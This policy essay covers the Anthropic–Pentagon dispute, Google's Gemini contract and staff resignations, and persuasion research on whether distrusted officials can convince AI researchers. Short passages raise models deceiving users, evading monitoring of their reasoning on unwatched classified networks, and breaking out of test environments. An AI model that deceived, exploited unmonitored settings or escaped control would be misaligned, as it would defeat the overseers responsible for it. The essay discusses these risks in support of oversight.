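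Both rulings remain in force. Lin's injunction blocks the broader measures, but the Pentagon can still exclude Claude from its own contracts, and it had set a deadline of 30 September to end all its work with Anthropic. On 13 October the company asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Foretek (2026) reported on 18 November, in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, that the Trump administration had urged the court to refuse. The request was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to take the case because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

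AI safety researchers have a professional reason to care about the outcome, because developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and the majority counted Claude's training among the things that could constrain military operations. Seventeen former national security officials, who had served under presidents of both parties, told the court in October that this could discourage companies from building safeguards at all. They argued that no company could keep a promise to develop its products safely if "any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation". MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* names the former director of national intelligence Avril Haines among them. If an official now urged researchers to build more safeguards, they might ask which ones the Pentagon would accept.

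### What Google agreed to

On 27 April news broke that Google had signed an agreement to put its Gemini models on classified networks. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) reported that on 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI.

The public knows Google's contract only from fragments in the press. The Pentagon may use the models for "any lawful government purpose". Free Press Journal's *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'* reports that the contract also says the system is "not intended for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, and that Google has no right to control or veto the government's lawful operational decisions. Turner adds that the contract says what the Pentagon "should not" do with the models. According to IBTimes UK's summary, the limit on autonomous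 weapons, including target selection, applies only where they lack "appropriate human oversight and control".

The terms that favour the Pentagon are firm. They permit "any lawful government purpose", and Google has given up the power to withdraw that permission in a particular case. The limits are much weaker. Saying that a product is not intended for something describes only what its maker had in mind. "Should not" normally expresses advice, while contract drafters tend to use "shall not" or "must not" to forbid something. "Appropriate" is no more precise here than in the Pentagon's own directive on autonomous weapons.

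Only the requirement that uses be lawful really restrains the Pentagon. Suppose an intelligence office used Gemini to compile profiles of people who had attended a protest, from records it already legally held. Google could say that it had not intended this use, but under the reported terms it could not stop the office, even if it found out. Turner says that legislators did not write the surveillance laws with AI in mind. Platformer, a technology newsletter, argues that Americans' liberty now depends less on what data the government has than on whether it can quickly make sense of them. For decades the government had too few analysts to read everything, which protected people in practice even where the law did not. A capable model could remove that protection without anyone breaking the law.

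Google has said that it stands by a consensus against using AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. It may well mean this, and it can still turn down work before signing a contract. Turner acknowledges that Google stopped bidding for a drone contract, apparently after an ethics review. But reviewers can weigh only the uses they know about, and a contract for any lawful purpose does not specify the uses.

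### Letters and resignations

Researchers began to protest before Google had signed a deal. During the February ultimatum, employees of Google and OpenAI signed an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urging the rival companies to refuse the Pentagon's demands together. About 250 staff at Google DeepMind and Google's research division signed a petition, organised by Turner, that asked the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, to oppose a deal. Dean and other employees of competing companies then signed a court brief supporting Anthropic.

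The Google researchers who signed the brief doubted that the Pentagon would keep to limits, and the brief made some officials more suspicious of Google. People at the Pentagon were already reluctant to rely on the company because it had dropped Project Maven in 2018, according to a New York Times report that Turner quotes. The signatures reminded them of that decision, and some in the administration feared that Google would agree to broad use and later back out.

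In April more than 600 Google employees asked the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse all classified AI work. They made up about 0.3 percent of a workforce of nearly 195,000, whereas almost 5 percent had signed the petition against Maven. Staff may have come to accept military work, and they may also have had more to lose by objecting. Laura Nolan, who resigned over Maven, told Fortune (2026) that layoffs and cost-cutting had weakened employees' influence. Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist who left DeepMind in October, wrote that staff were afraid to speak because their contracts barred them from publicly criticising the company. Google says it has safe channels for concerns and strict policies against retaliation.

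Some DeepMind staff sought other kinds of leverage, asking the company in May to recognise a union. Fortune (2026) reported that they wanted an independent ethics body and the right to refuse projects on moral grounds, and also reported plans for research strikes. A right to refuse would let researchers avoid work they considered immoral, but it would not help them find out what the Pentagon did with a model they had already helped to build.

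Turner resigned in June. He had proposed detailed rules for military use of Google's models, and he writes that senior managers kept assuring him that Google would never sign an "all lawful use" deal. When Google signed one, he could no longer work. He particularly distrusted a statement by Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, that the company's principles had not changed, because Hassabis had helped announce the removal of its promises on weapons and surveillance. Antena 3's *Un inginer de la Google a demisionat din cauza acordului companiei* reports that Turner asked colleagues in a farewell message how he could rely on oversight he could not see if he could not trust a statement he could easily check. A Google spokesperson said the firm had been receptive to his ideas.

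Kirsch said he was "incredibly ashamed" when he heard about the deal in April. He later told the BBC that Google seemed to have no right to veto what the Pentagon did and "limited visibility" into how it used the models. He also thought current models were "not robust enough" for such work, according to Mint's *Google DeepMind Pentagon AI contract resignations*.

Sofia Liguori, an engineer in London, joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on moving power more efficiently through the electrical grid. She grew uneasy when she learned that Google supplied AI tools to Israel's military. The day after the Pentagon deal became public, she stopped work, using sick leave and holiday, and she resigned in October. She told Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, that she objected to technology that "automatically makes it easier to escalate the brutality of war".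 Better oversight would probably not have kept her at Google, because she objected to the work itself.

These people do not represent AI researchers in general. Most of their colleagues stayed, and some may approve of the contract. Jeff Dean also left Google in the summer, but Turner found no public evidence that the Pentagon was the reason. Still, anyone who wants to promote AI safety has reason to regret these departures, because Turner worked on safety, and an officer with a well-founded warning about Gemini might have wanted to bring it to someone like him.

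### The case against a supplier's veto

Voters choose the president and Congress, who decide what America's armed forces may do, and can remove them, but have no such power over the chief executive of Anthropic. A defender of the Pentagon would say that if the law allows too much surveillance, the remedy is to persuade Congress to change it. Otherwise the rules of war would depend partly on which company had won a contract. People who like Anthropic's two limits might feel differently about an executive who refused to let his model help defend an ally. Trump put the argument crudely, saying he would not let the company "dictate how our great military fights and wins wars".

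Joel Thayer, of a think tank that supports the Pentagon's position, accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling in Anthropic PBC* (2026) that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he argues that a military that depends on a supplier cannot make the plans it needs if the supplier keeps control over lawful uses of the product.

A ship's crew might use a model to sort incoming missiles from decoys. If the model refuses to continue because the task looks too much like autonomous killing, the crew may have only seconds to manage without it. The Pentagon told the court that it feared loss of life if a model would not cooperate during an operation, and the majority found this fear reasonable. A written ban on fully autonomous weapons might cause trouble even if the model worked perfectly, because people disagree about what counts as one, and a commander under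 attack cannot wait for lawyers to decide whether an air-defence system qualifies.

The Pentagon also denies wanting to do what Anthropic fears. Its spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. Critics ask why, then, it would not put those limits in the contract. The Pentagon could answer that it objects to the precedent, since a supplier that wins two reasonable limits may ask for a third.

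This is a strong argument against letting a company intervene in the middle of a battle. It is weaker against a limit that both sides agree on in advance, because a commander who knows that Claude is not available for a certain task can use something else. Anthropic's two exceptions were limits of this kind. Its statement that a particular operation would break its terms came closer to intervening mid-battle, and an officer might reasonably have found it alarming. Even so, the limits would protect soldiers if Anthropic was right about its own product, since a weapon that picks the wrong target can kill them, just as a model that refuses to help can.

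The appeal to democracy justifies the Pentagon in finding other suppliers, as it soon did, but not obviously in forbidding contractors to buy Claude for work unrelated to defence. Varona (2026) reports in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* that Anthropic now argues the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. The appeal to democracy also depends on Congress and the courts being able to find out what the military does with a model. Classification makes this harder for them too, though they have more access than a company does.

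### Whom the objectors distrust

Not everyone who leaves Google over a Pentagon contract mainly distrusts the Pentagon. Much of Turner's anger is at Google's managers, who by his account broke their assurances. Even if an officer were entirely honest with him about how her unit uses Gemini, that would give him no reason to believe Hassabis.

Others distrust the current administration. Turner started his campaign after immigration officers killed two people in January, and he did not trust the word "lawful" from a government that claimed a legal right to kill more than 150 people in boats off Venezuela. Paul reported in *Google faces exodus after AI workers resign over tech giant's military contracts* that René Mayrhofer, a director of security for Google's Android software who also resigned, wrote that what the current government called lawful had repeatedly broken international law. A later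 administration might win these critics back by interpreting the law differently. A serving officer can refuse a plainly illegal order, but she does not choose the lawyers who interpret the law for the government.

Turner does not seem to object to armed forces as such, so an officer could find some common ground with someone like him. He thought his rules should allow trustworthy uses such as missile defence. He also thought a ban on all classified contracts was the wrong limit, but he signed the April letter because he preferred that limit to none.

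Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this text for signs that a model is deceiving its users. Google's staff cannot read it on a classified network. One of Turner's worries is that, by default, nobody with the right training will read it there, which would make a military network an attractive place for a model that was trying to escape control. He hopes that the armed forces will develop the expertise to monitor models themselves. An officer responsible for such a network could press for trained people to do this without asking the president or Google to change anything.

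The colonel might also agree with Kirsch about robustness. If her tests show that language models are too unreliable to deploy in the field, they support one of his reasons for resigning. Her difficulty would be with her own department, which has told its commanders to move faster.

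## Whether a distrusted speaker can be believed

Premise 3, that listeners discount a message from a speaker they distrust, has fairly good experimental support. The stronger claim, that a message can't persuade without trust, has much less. People with a reason to study an argument can accept it from someone whose reputation doesn't impress them, and a warning that requires the speaker to give something up may persuade people who would ignore one that doesn't.

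### Credible and non-credible sources

Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave Yale history students four short articles on current questions, such as whether anyone could yet build a practical atomic submarine. Each article had two versions with opposing conclusions, and each version ended with the name of either a credible or a non-credible source. Some students read that the physicist Robert Oppenheimer had written the submarine article, while others read the same text under the name of *Pravda*, the Soviet Communist Party's newspaper. Five days earlier, 94 percent of the students had rated Oppenheimer trustworthy, and 1 percent had rated *Pravda* trustworthy.

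The main results come from 61 students who attended all three sessions and read 244 articles between them. When the source was credible, opinion moved toward the article's conclusion in 23 percent of cases, after subtracting the cases where it moved away. When the source was not credible, the figure was 6.6 percent. On submarines, the figures were 36 percent and zero. The effect of distrust varied by subject. A film-gossip columnist moved slightly more students on the future of cinemas than *Fortune* magazine did, though only 21 percent trusted her and 89 percent trusted *Fortune*.

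Although distrust kept the students from accepting a source's conclusion, they learned about as much from sources they distrusted as from those they trusted. They answered 82 percent of factual questions correctly after reading a non-credible source and 84 percent after a credible one. Likewise, a researcher who doubts the colonel's conclusion may still remember that her model failed when the enemy jammed the radio, and test that himself.

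After four weeks, agreement with the credible sources had fallen by 10.7 points and agreement with the non-credible ones had risen by 7.4, which left them almost level. Hovland and Weiss thought the students had stopped connecting the arguments with the people who made them. But an official whom researchers distrust cannot rely on such a gain. Gillig and Greenwald (1974), in *Is It Time to Lay the Sleeper Effect to Rest?*, repeated an experiment of this kind seven times with 656 people and found no delayed gain for distrusted sources. The advantage of trusted sources did fade, at least when listeners had not prepared to argue back. Hovland and Weiss also expected no delayed gain when people think of the speaker whenever they think of the issue, which may well be true of a general talking about military AI.

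Every article in the Yale experiment named its source, so we can't tell whether Oppenheimer's name made students more likely to believe a claim or *Pravda*'s name made them less likely to. If trusted names help and distrusted names do no harm, an official whom researchers distrust would be at least as persuasive to them as an anonymous report. The students also couldn't check a claim about submarines, whereas an AI researcher can often test a claim about a model.

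Hovland and Weiss describe an earlier experiment that used an orientation film made by the US Army. Viewers who thought the film was propaganda changed their opinions less than those who thought it was meant to inform. But people who suspect propaganda may be hard to persuade of anything, so Hovland and Weiss varied the source themselves.

### Personal stakes and strong arguments

In *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (1981), Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman played 145 University of Missouri students a recording in favour of requiring all students to pass a comprehensive exam before graduating. They told half the students that the university might introduce the exam the following year, and the other half that it would take ten years, by which time they would have left. Some heard that the proposal came from a national commission chaired by a Princeton professor,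 and others that it came from a local high school class.

The arguments also varied in strength. A strong one was that such exams had reversed a decline in test scores at other universities, and a weak one was that a friend of the author had taken such an exam and now had a prestigious job. The table shows the students' average attitudes on a standardised scale, where a higher number means more support for the exam. Students who heard no recording scored −0.18.

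| Arguments and source | Exam next year | Exam in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Strong arguments, commission | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Strong arguments, high-school class | 0.61 | −0.12 |
| Weak arguments, commission | −0.38 | 0.25 |
| Weak arguments, high-school class | −0.58 | −0.64 |

Students whom the exam would affect found strong arguments almost as persuasive from a high-school class as from the commission, while the other students judged mainly by the source. The colonel might therefore do best with people whose own work is at stake. An engineer whose product contains the model the colonel tested has a reason to study her data, but a researcher in another field may rely on his opinion of colonels.

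Petty and colleagues also asked how well qualified the author was to speak on the topic, on a scale from 1 to 11. Naming the commission instead of the school as the source raised the average rating from 5.7 to 6.8. Giving strong arguments instead of weak ones raised it from 4.9 to 7.6. Strong arguments therefore improved the author's standing more than an impressive name did, which counts against the view that trust has to come first. The students saw little difference between the two sources, so the experiment may understate how much a source can matter. Even so, that small difference had a clear effect when the exam was ten years away.

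A more serious limitation is that Petty and colleagues varied the source's expertise, and nobody had reason to think the high-school class was lying. Researchers who distrust the Pentagon often doubt its integrity or benevolence instead. Chaiken (1980) came a little closer by varying how likable the speaker was. She found that people with a stake in the issue responded to the number of arguments and not to likability, while people without a stake did the reverse. But Petty and colleagues pointed out that people can notice a message has six arguments instead of two without considering whether the arguments are good.

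Disliking a speaker is different from suspecting him of lying. The strong case for the exam relied on statistics from other universities, which the students could not check while they listened. If they had thought the author might have invented the figures, his best argument would have done little to persuade them. An official whom researchers suspect of dishonesty needs arguments that don't depend on his word.

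### How far a warning should move a listener

When a listener's only evidence is the speaker's word, a simple calculation can show how much trust matters. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a widely used model has a dangerous fault, and an official warns her that it does. An honest official would give this warning 90 percent of the time when the fault is real and 10 percent of the time when it is not, since honest testers make mistakes. A self-serving official would give it 70 percent of the time whether or not the fault is real, perhaps because alarm is good for his budget.

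Suppose first that she is 90 percent sure he is honest. The chance that he warns her is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.88 if the fault is real, and 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.16 if it is not. She started with a 20 percent chance that the fault was real, so the chance of a real fault and a warning is 0.2 × 0.88 = 0.176, and the chance of no fault and a warning is 0.8 × 0.16 = 0.128. Given his warning, the probability that the fault is real is 0.176 / (0.176 + 0.128), or 58 percent.

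The table repeats these steps for a researcher who is only 30 percent sure that the official is honest. In the last row, an official loses something by giving the warning, so a self-serving official would give it only 10 percent of the time, whether or not the fault is real.

| Listener and warning | Chance of a warning if the fault is real | Chance of a warning if it is not | Belief in the fault after the warning |
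|---|---|---|---|
| 90% sure of honesty, cheap warning | 0.88 | 0.16 | 0.176 ÷ 0.304 = 58% |
| 30% sure of honesty, cheap warning | 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.76 | 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.52 | 0.152 ÷ 0.568 = 27% |
| 30% sure of honesty, costly warning | 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34 | 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.10 | 0.068 ÷ 0.148 = 46% |

Trust makes a large difference when the official gives up little to send a warning. The trusting researcher concludes that the fault is probably real, while the sceptic raises her estimate of that probability only from 20 to 27 percent. But when the official has to give up something significant to send the warning, the sceptic's estimate rises to 46 percent, although her opinion of the official beforehand was just as low.

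The warning should also change her estimate of his honesty. An honest official would warn her 26 percent of the time overall (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1). If he loses nothing by warning her, the probability that he is honest falls from 30 percent to 14 (0.3 × 0.26 ÷ 0.568), because most such warnings come from self-serving officials. If warning her hurts his own interests, the probability rises to 53 percent (0.3 × 0.26 ÷ 0.148), so the warning itself creates some of the trust that was supposed to come before it.

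Evidence that the sceptic can check may persuade her even more. Suppose she hears a warning that takes the official little effort to give, and her belief that the model has the fault reaches 27 percent. She then runs her own test, which gives the right answer 90 percent of the time. If the test finds the fault, her belief rises to 77 percent, well above that of the trusting researcher who only took the official's word. She needs to choose the test herself, or at least understand it, because a dishonest official could publish a test that any model would fail.

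Trust is a precondition in one case, when the researcher cannot check anything and is certain that the official is self-serving. Her estimate should then stay at 20 percent whatever he says, even if giving the warning harms his own interests. That harm would matter only by making it more likely that he is honest, and she has ruled that out. Few people are that certain, but official secrecy often makes checking impossible, so the claim that trust must come first is close to true for a warning about a classified system.

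The percentages are invented, and real listeners do not reason so neatly. The 46 percent figure depends heavily on the assumption that self-serving officials rarely give warnings that hurt their own interests. If they gave such warnings 40 percent of the time, the sceptic's figure would be only 31 percent.

### Warnings against interest

The colonel seems to be taking a risk with her warning, because her department has told its commanders to move faster and she is telling a room full of strangers that a technology it wants is not ready. An official who told researchers to worry about Chinese models would risk much less. When Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, voiced concern about Anthropic's Mythos model in June 2026, the Pentagon was in court against the company. His concern may have been sincere and correct, but a sceptic could suppose that he would have voiced it even if it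 were not.

Some evidence from politics suggests that people give extra weight to speakers who take a position not expected of them. Bolsen, Palm and Kingsland (2019), in *The Impact of Message Source on the Effectiveness of Communications About Climate Change*, showed 1,850 Americans an article calling for cuts in greenhouse gas emissions. Versions of the article stressed either the environment or national security, and attributed the appeal to climate scientists, military leaders, Republican leaders, Democratic leaders or no named source.

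Appeals from Republican leaders would have surprised readers, because their party is more sceptical about climate change. Republicans who read the leaders' environmental appeal became more convinced that climate change threatened the environment and that scientists agreed about its causes. Those who read the leaders' security appeal became less inclined to think that politics drives climate research, by nearly a point on a seven-point scale. Bolsen and colleagues suggest that readers may have taken the statement as a costly signal, and therefore a sign of honesty.

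Party loyalty would explain the result equally well, since Republicans may believe Republican leaders whatever they say. Democrats' reactions might have settled the question, but most Democrats in the sample already accepted nearly everything in the article, so their views could hardly shift. The experiment therefore shows that a trusted speaker can persuade his own side of something it doubts, but it leaves open the harder question of whether people would believe a distrusted speaker who warns against his own interest.

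The audience also has to know what such a speaker's interest is. A researcher who has never followed Pentagon politics may not realise that the colonel is risking anything. If he does, he may look for a hidden motive. She could be criticising a language model because her office wants money to build a better one, or because a rival office chose it. David Parnas's resignation from the missile-defence panel was easier to interpret, because he gave up a paid position and publicly explained why.

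### Military messengers on climate change

Several experimenters have tested whether soldiers can persuade Americans to worry about climate change. Their results may be relevant to AI because in both cases the military is warning of a hazard outside its usual work.

In the experiment by Bolsen and colleagues, naming military leaders as the source made readers more likely to see climate change as a threat to national security, whichever version of the article they read. It did not make them see a greater threat to the environment or support new laws, so the officers were persuasive only about the subject they knew. Some caution is appropriate because the experiment compared eight versions of the article with an unattributed one on seven measures, and about three of those 56 comparisons would look significant by chance alone.

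Motta, Ralston and Spindel (2021), in *A call to arms for climate change?*, used an ordinary soldier instead of a leader. They had about 1,700 American adults read a short opinion piece by either a climate scientist or a soldier with ten years in the Army, while a comparison group read about the history of baseball. Among the strongest conservatives, the predicted share who believed that humans cause climate change was 38 percent for those who read the soldier's piece on national security and 16 percent for those who read about baseball. The predicted shares who were seriously concerned about climate change were 31 and 19 percent, but this difference is less certain.

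Strong liberals mostly believed already that humans cause climate change, and they were worried whichever article they read. The soldier did not change conservatives' views on policy. His effect on their beliefs may be smaller than the 22-point gap suggests, because the comparison group read only about baseball, and any article on climate change could have produced part of that gap. Motta and colleagues acknowledge that people may forget such a message within days and that people hear many opposing messages.

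Another experiment found the reverse. Payne, Gainous and Merry (2021) report in *Do Source cues or frames matter?* that a message from the US military generally weakened belief in human-caused climate change among both Republicans and Democrats, while one from the Environmental Protection Agency did better. They had chosen the military because it was the public institution that Americans trusted most. If they are right, people may not believe even a widely trusted institution about a subject they associate with someone else.

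A field test had more encouraging results. *Tailored messaging increases understanding of climate change* (2021) describes how Matthew Goldberg and colleagues ran online video advertisements for a month and surveyed 1,600 people in the targeted districts before and after. Republicans' understanding of the dangers of climate change rose by several percentage points. The Journalist's Resource reported that one of the four people in the videos was Ron Keys, a retired Air Force general who called climate change a threat to the country. The others were an evangelical Christian academic, a former Republican congressman and the Republican head of a think tank, so the test can't show how much of the rise was due to Keys.

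The messages most clearly moved conservatives, who tend to trust the military. Motta and colleagues picked soldiers as speakers for that reason. AI researchers are nearly the opposite audience, since those Zhang and colleagues surveyed ranked the US military near the bottom for trust. The experiments thus support premise 3 by showing that trust helps a military speaker, but they don't show what happens when the speaker lacks it.

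### When a distrusted sponsor harms the cause

Republicans listening to Democrats are a closer parallel to AI researchers listening to the Pentagon. When Bolsen and colleagues named Democratic leaders as the source of the environmental appeal, Republican readers were more likely to call climate change a hoax and to say that politics drives climate research than Republicans who read the same words with no source named. The appeal failed to persuade them, and naming its sponsor also lowered their opinion of the science itself.

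In the same experiment, when climate scientists were the ones warning about national security, readers became less convinced that climate change was happening and less willing to support laws against it. Readers may have resented the scientists for speaking outside their field. If so, the colonel should describe how models fail under jamming and leave others to say how researchers should redesign them.

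In the calculation above, backlash never occurs, because a self-serving official is equally likely to give a warning whether or not the fault is real. At worst, he tells the listener nothing. Her belief that the fault is real falls only if she thinks he is more likely to warn about an imaginary fault than a real one. For example, suppose she is 30 percent sure that he is honest, and thinks that if he isn't, he would warn about an imaginary fault 70 percent of the time but a real one only 30 percent of the time. Her belief then drops from 20 percent to 19 percent. Hardly anyone has reason to think this of an officer who reports a technical fault.

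Backlash among partisans probably has more to do with identity than with such suspicions. Republicans who heard Democrats demanding climate action could see it as the other side's cause. The same could happen to AI safety if the Pentagon became its best-known advocate. Researchers who oppose military work might start to think "safety" means weapons that work properly, and avoid colleagues who use the word.

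There is little sign that messages from distrusted speakers have backfired. When CSET showed AI professionals the Pentagon's ethical principles, hardly any became less willing to work with it. In the Missouri experiment, weak arguments from the high-school class left students less favourable to the exam than students who had heard nothing, but the difference could have been due to chance. The risk is probably greatest for public campaigns and smallest for fault reports with data attached, because people can discuss the data as well as the sender.

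### An experiment on AI researchers

None of these experimenters recruited AI researchers. CSET asked respondents whether the ethical principles had influenced them, and people are not always good judges of that.

A better test could follow the design used by Bolsen and colleagues. An experimenter could email researchers who recently published at leading machine-learning conferences the same one-page warning about a fault in a widely used model. A third would read that it came from a Pentagon testing office, a third that it came from a university laboratory, and a third would see no source. The last group would provide the neutral comparison that Hovland and Weiss lacked. Half of each group would also get the test data and code, while the other half would get only a summary.

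The experimenter could avoid lying to anyone by using a real fault that a Pentagon office and a university had both confirmed, and naming only one of the two institutions to each reader. She should measure trust in the military about a week earlier, among many other questions, as Hovland and Weiss did, so that readers do not guess the purpose. Readers would state the probability that the fault was real before and after reading the warning. Recording what they did next, such as whether they opened the data, ran the code or forwarded the warning to a colleague, would reveal more. The experimenter could ask again after four weeks, at first without mentioning the source.

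The most important question is whether publishing the data narrows the gap between the Pentagon and the university, and answering it would need a large sample. Zhang and colleagues got 524 responses from 3,030 invitations. With that many people split evenly into six groups, the experimenter would have an 80 percent chance of detecting an average difference of about 0.3 standard deviations between two sources. A change in the gap would have to be about 0.6 standard deviations for her to have the same chance of detecting it. Detecting a change of 0.3 would take about 2,100 people, or about 12,000 invitations at the same response rate. She would need fewer people if each read several warnings from different sources, as the Yale students did, but this would make the experiment's purpose easier to guess.

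If researchers with little trust in the military ignored the Pentagon's warning even when they had the data, but acted on the university's, that would be strong evidence that trust has to come first. If they ignored the Pentagon's warning only when it came as a summary without the data, officials could reach them by releasing data, without waiting for them to trust the Pentagon more. If money allowed, the experimenter could add a fourth group, who would read a warning in which the Pentagon office criticised a system its own department had bought. If researchers acted on that warning as often as on the university's, the colonel's best chance of being heard would be to begin with her department's failures.

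## Commitments that outsiders can check

A colonel who begins by admitting her own department's failures gives researchers some reason to believe her. A department could give them a similar reason by accepting limits that a less trustworthy one would refuse. Premise 4, that a military can do things that raise researchers' trust, depends partly on whether outsiders could tell that the military was keeping to such limits.

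### Lessons from the Cold War

States have the same difficulty with each other. In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), the political scientist Andrew Kydd asked how a state that only wants security can convince a rival that it is not planning an attack. Saying so achieves little, since an aggressor would say it too. The state has to send a costly signal, an action that an aggressor would lose too much by taking. Kydd's main example is the end of the Cold War. In December 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev announced that, whatever the West did, the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 troops and withdraw from Eastern Europe several tank divisions that it would have needed to invade Western Europe.

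In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a method for rivals who do not trust each other. One side announces a small concession, carries it out on schedule without waiting for an agreement, and invites the other to respond. The concession should be easy to verify and should leave the first side able to defend itself. If the rival responds in kind, the next step can be larger.

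President Kennedy did something like this in June 1963, when he said that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. Within two months the Americans, Soviets and British had signed a test ban treaty. Osgood's method may have contributed little to it, because the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both sides and they had been negotiating for years. But the treaty banned the tests that each side could check from abroad and left out underground tests, which were harder to detect, because the two sides could not agree on inspections.

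Some people now want to apply Cold War methods to military AI. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* recommends confidence-building measures, which help rivals avoid accidental war, and suggests that the United States and China might agree on human involvement in early-warning systems. Unlike rival states, AI researchers have no weapons to give up in return, but they can offer or withhold their work.

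### A limit that only one military would sign

Suppose researchers will cooperate with a military that signs a binding limit on some disputed use of AI, such as profiling people from bulk data, and that their cooperation is worth 5 to any military. A restrained military has little interest in that use and would lose 2 by giving it up, while an unrestrained military relies on it and would lose 10.

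| | Restrained military | Unrestrained military |
|---|---|---|
| Binding limit | 5 − 2 = 3, so it signs | 5 − 10 = −5, so it refuses |
| Limit that nobody can enforce | 5 − 0 = 5, so it signs | 5 − 0 = 5, so it signs |

If researchers thought a military had a 30 percent chance of being restrained, seeing it sign the binding limit should raise their estimate to nearly 100 percent. Seeing it sign the unenforceable limit shouldn't change their estimate, because an unrestrained military would sign that too.

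Most real limits lie in between. An unrestrained military might sign and secretly carry on until inspectors caught it. Signing would gain it 5, and having to stop would lose it 10. If inspectors had a 40 percent chance of catching it, its expected loss would be only 4, so it would sign. Researchers can learn something from the signature only if that chance is better than even. The signature is also weaker evidence if a later government may cancel the limit. If inspectors have a 70 percent chance of catching a breach and the limit lasts only 60 percent of the time researchers expected, the expected loss falls to 10 × 0.7 × 0.6, or 4.2. The unrestrained military would now sign, although either weakness alone would have left the expected loss above 5.

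A refusal can also mislead. If the Pentagon can buy similar models from several companies, one company's cooperation may be worth only 1 to it, and even a restrained military would not give up 2 to get that. Its rejection of Anthropic's limits therefore does not prove that it wants to do what they forbid. If researchers' cooperation were worth 12, both the restrained and the unrestrained military would sign. Researchers with a lot to offer must therefore ask the military to give up more if they want to learn anything from its answer.

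These numbers are invented, and researchers rarely know how much a military would lose by accepting a limit. They can more easily find out who could detect a breach and who could cancel the promise. The table below lists both for five commitment devices, as they would work in the United States.

| Device | What the military promises | Who can check | Who can revoke it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract clause | Not to use a model for certain purposes | The developer, if it can monitor use | Either side, by renegotiating or not renewing |
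| Statute | To obey a limit set by Congress | Courts, congressional committees and inspectors general | Congress, usually with the president's agreement |
| Published test results | That a system fails no more often than stated | Anyone who has the model and the test data | Nobody, once they are out, though officials can stop publishing new ones |
| Accident disclosure | To report every failure above a stated severity | Witnesses and journalists, in part | The defence secretary, for future accidents |
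| Inspection by cleared researchers | To let them examine classified uses | The inspectors | The government, by withdrawing access or clearances |

### Contracts and laws

*Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (Axios, April 2026) compared OpenAI's and Google's contracts. OpenAI said it kept "full discretion" over its safety mechanisms, while Google had reportedly agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request. Both companies claimed the same red lines. OpenAI's limits are stronger if its account is right, because a model that refuses forbidden requests enforces them even when nobody is monitoring its use. But a university researcher who cannot read either contract has to take the companies' word for what they contain.

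A statute is public and harder to undo than a policy, which a minister can rewrite. Official wording on human control of weapons is mostly policy. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, lists American, British and NATO examples. *On AI Red Lines in Defense Contracts*, an online essay, points out that only a few American statutes limit which weapons the armed forces may use, and that none of its examples concerns AI. Congress has sometimes restricted mines through spending bills. According to Axios, outside groups hoped Congress would put AI safeguards into the annual defence bill.

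Such a law would make it safer for researchers to cooperate, but it would be little evidence of the military's character, because Congress would have imposed it. Officials could provide better evidence by publicly asking for the law, particularly if it would stop their own department from doing something it had found useful.

### Tests against established safety standards

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West argue that general-purpose models should meet the same kind of safety standards as other defence systems. Under those standards, society first decides through its public institutions how much risk is acceptable in a particular use. Engineers then write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system stays within that level of risk in a defined environment. Khlaaf and West complain that AI companies choose their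 own thresholds and test models on general tasks. Aviation regulators, by contrast, certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements rather than using a general test for vehicles.

One example of a threshold scale is the four Safety Integrity Levels. A system at level 1 may fail as often as one time in ten when someone needs it. At level 4, the limit is between one time in 10,000 and one in 100,000. Craig Martell's demand that a battlefield chatbot be right 99.999 percent of the time is at the strictest end of level 4, if every wrong answer counts as a dangerous failure. To be 95 percent confident that a chatbot met his standard, testers would need about 300,000 trials without an error, in conditions like those of real use. Showing with the same confidence that it fails at most one time in a hundred would take about 300 error-free trials.

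A military that promised to publish its test results, and to withdraw systems that missed the threshold, would send a costly signal, because a careless military would have to withdraw more systems. The results would also show how well the military tests things, which would help researchers judge its safety messages in a way that even a sincere promise not to spy on citizens would not.

The Pentagon's Task Force Lima was meant to work out how to evaluate general-purpose models for defence, but according to Khlaaf and West it tested broad capabilities instead. It ended with the creation of a group for "rapid user-centric experimentation", and few details are available about how that group will do its testing. Khlaaf and West also cite Jane Overslaugh Rathbun, the Navy's chief information officer, who warned that commercial models had "inherent security vulnerabilities" and did not recommend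 them for operations.

An official might object that no language model could pass at level 4, so the proposal amounts to a ban. For choosing targets it probably does, at least for now. But a tool that translates routine letters could meet a lower level, and the army could keep using it. Researchers who worry about loss of control may instead find the proposal too weak. Khlaaf and West regard that danger as speculative, and a safety case covers a system only in a defined environment. The case would not cover an AI agent that broke out of that environment, so these researchers would want separate tests of whether an agent could do so.

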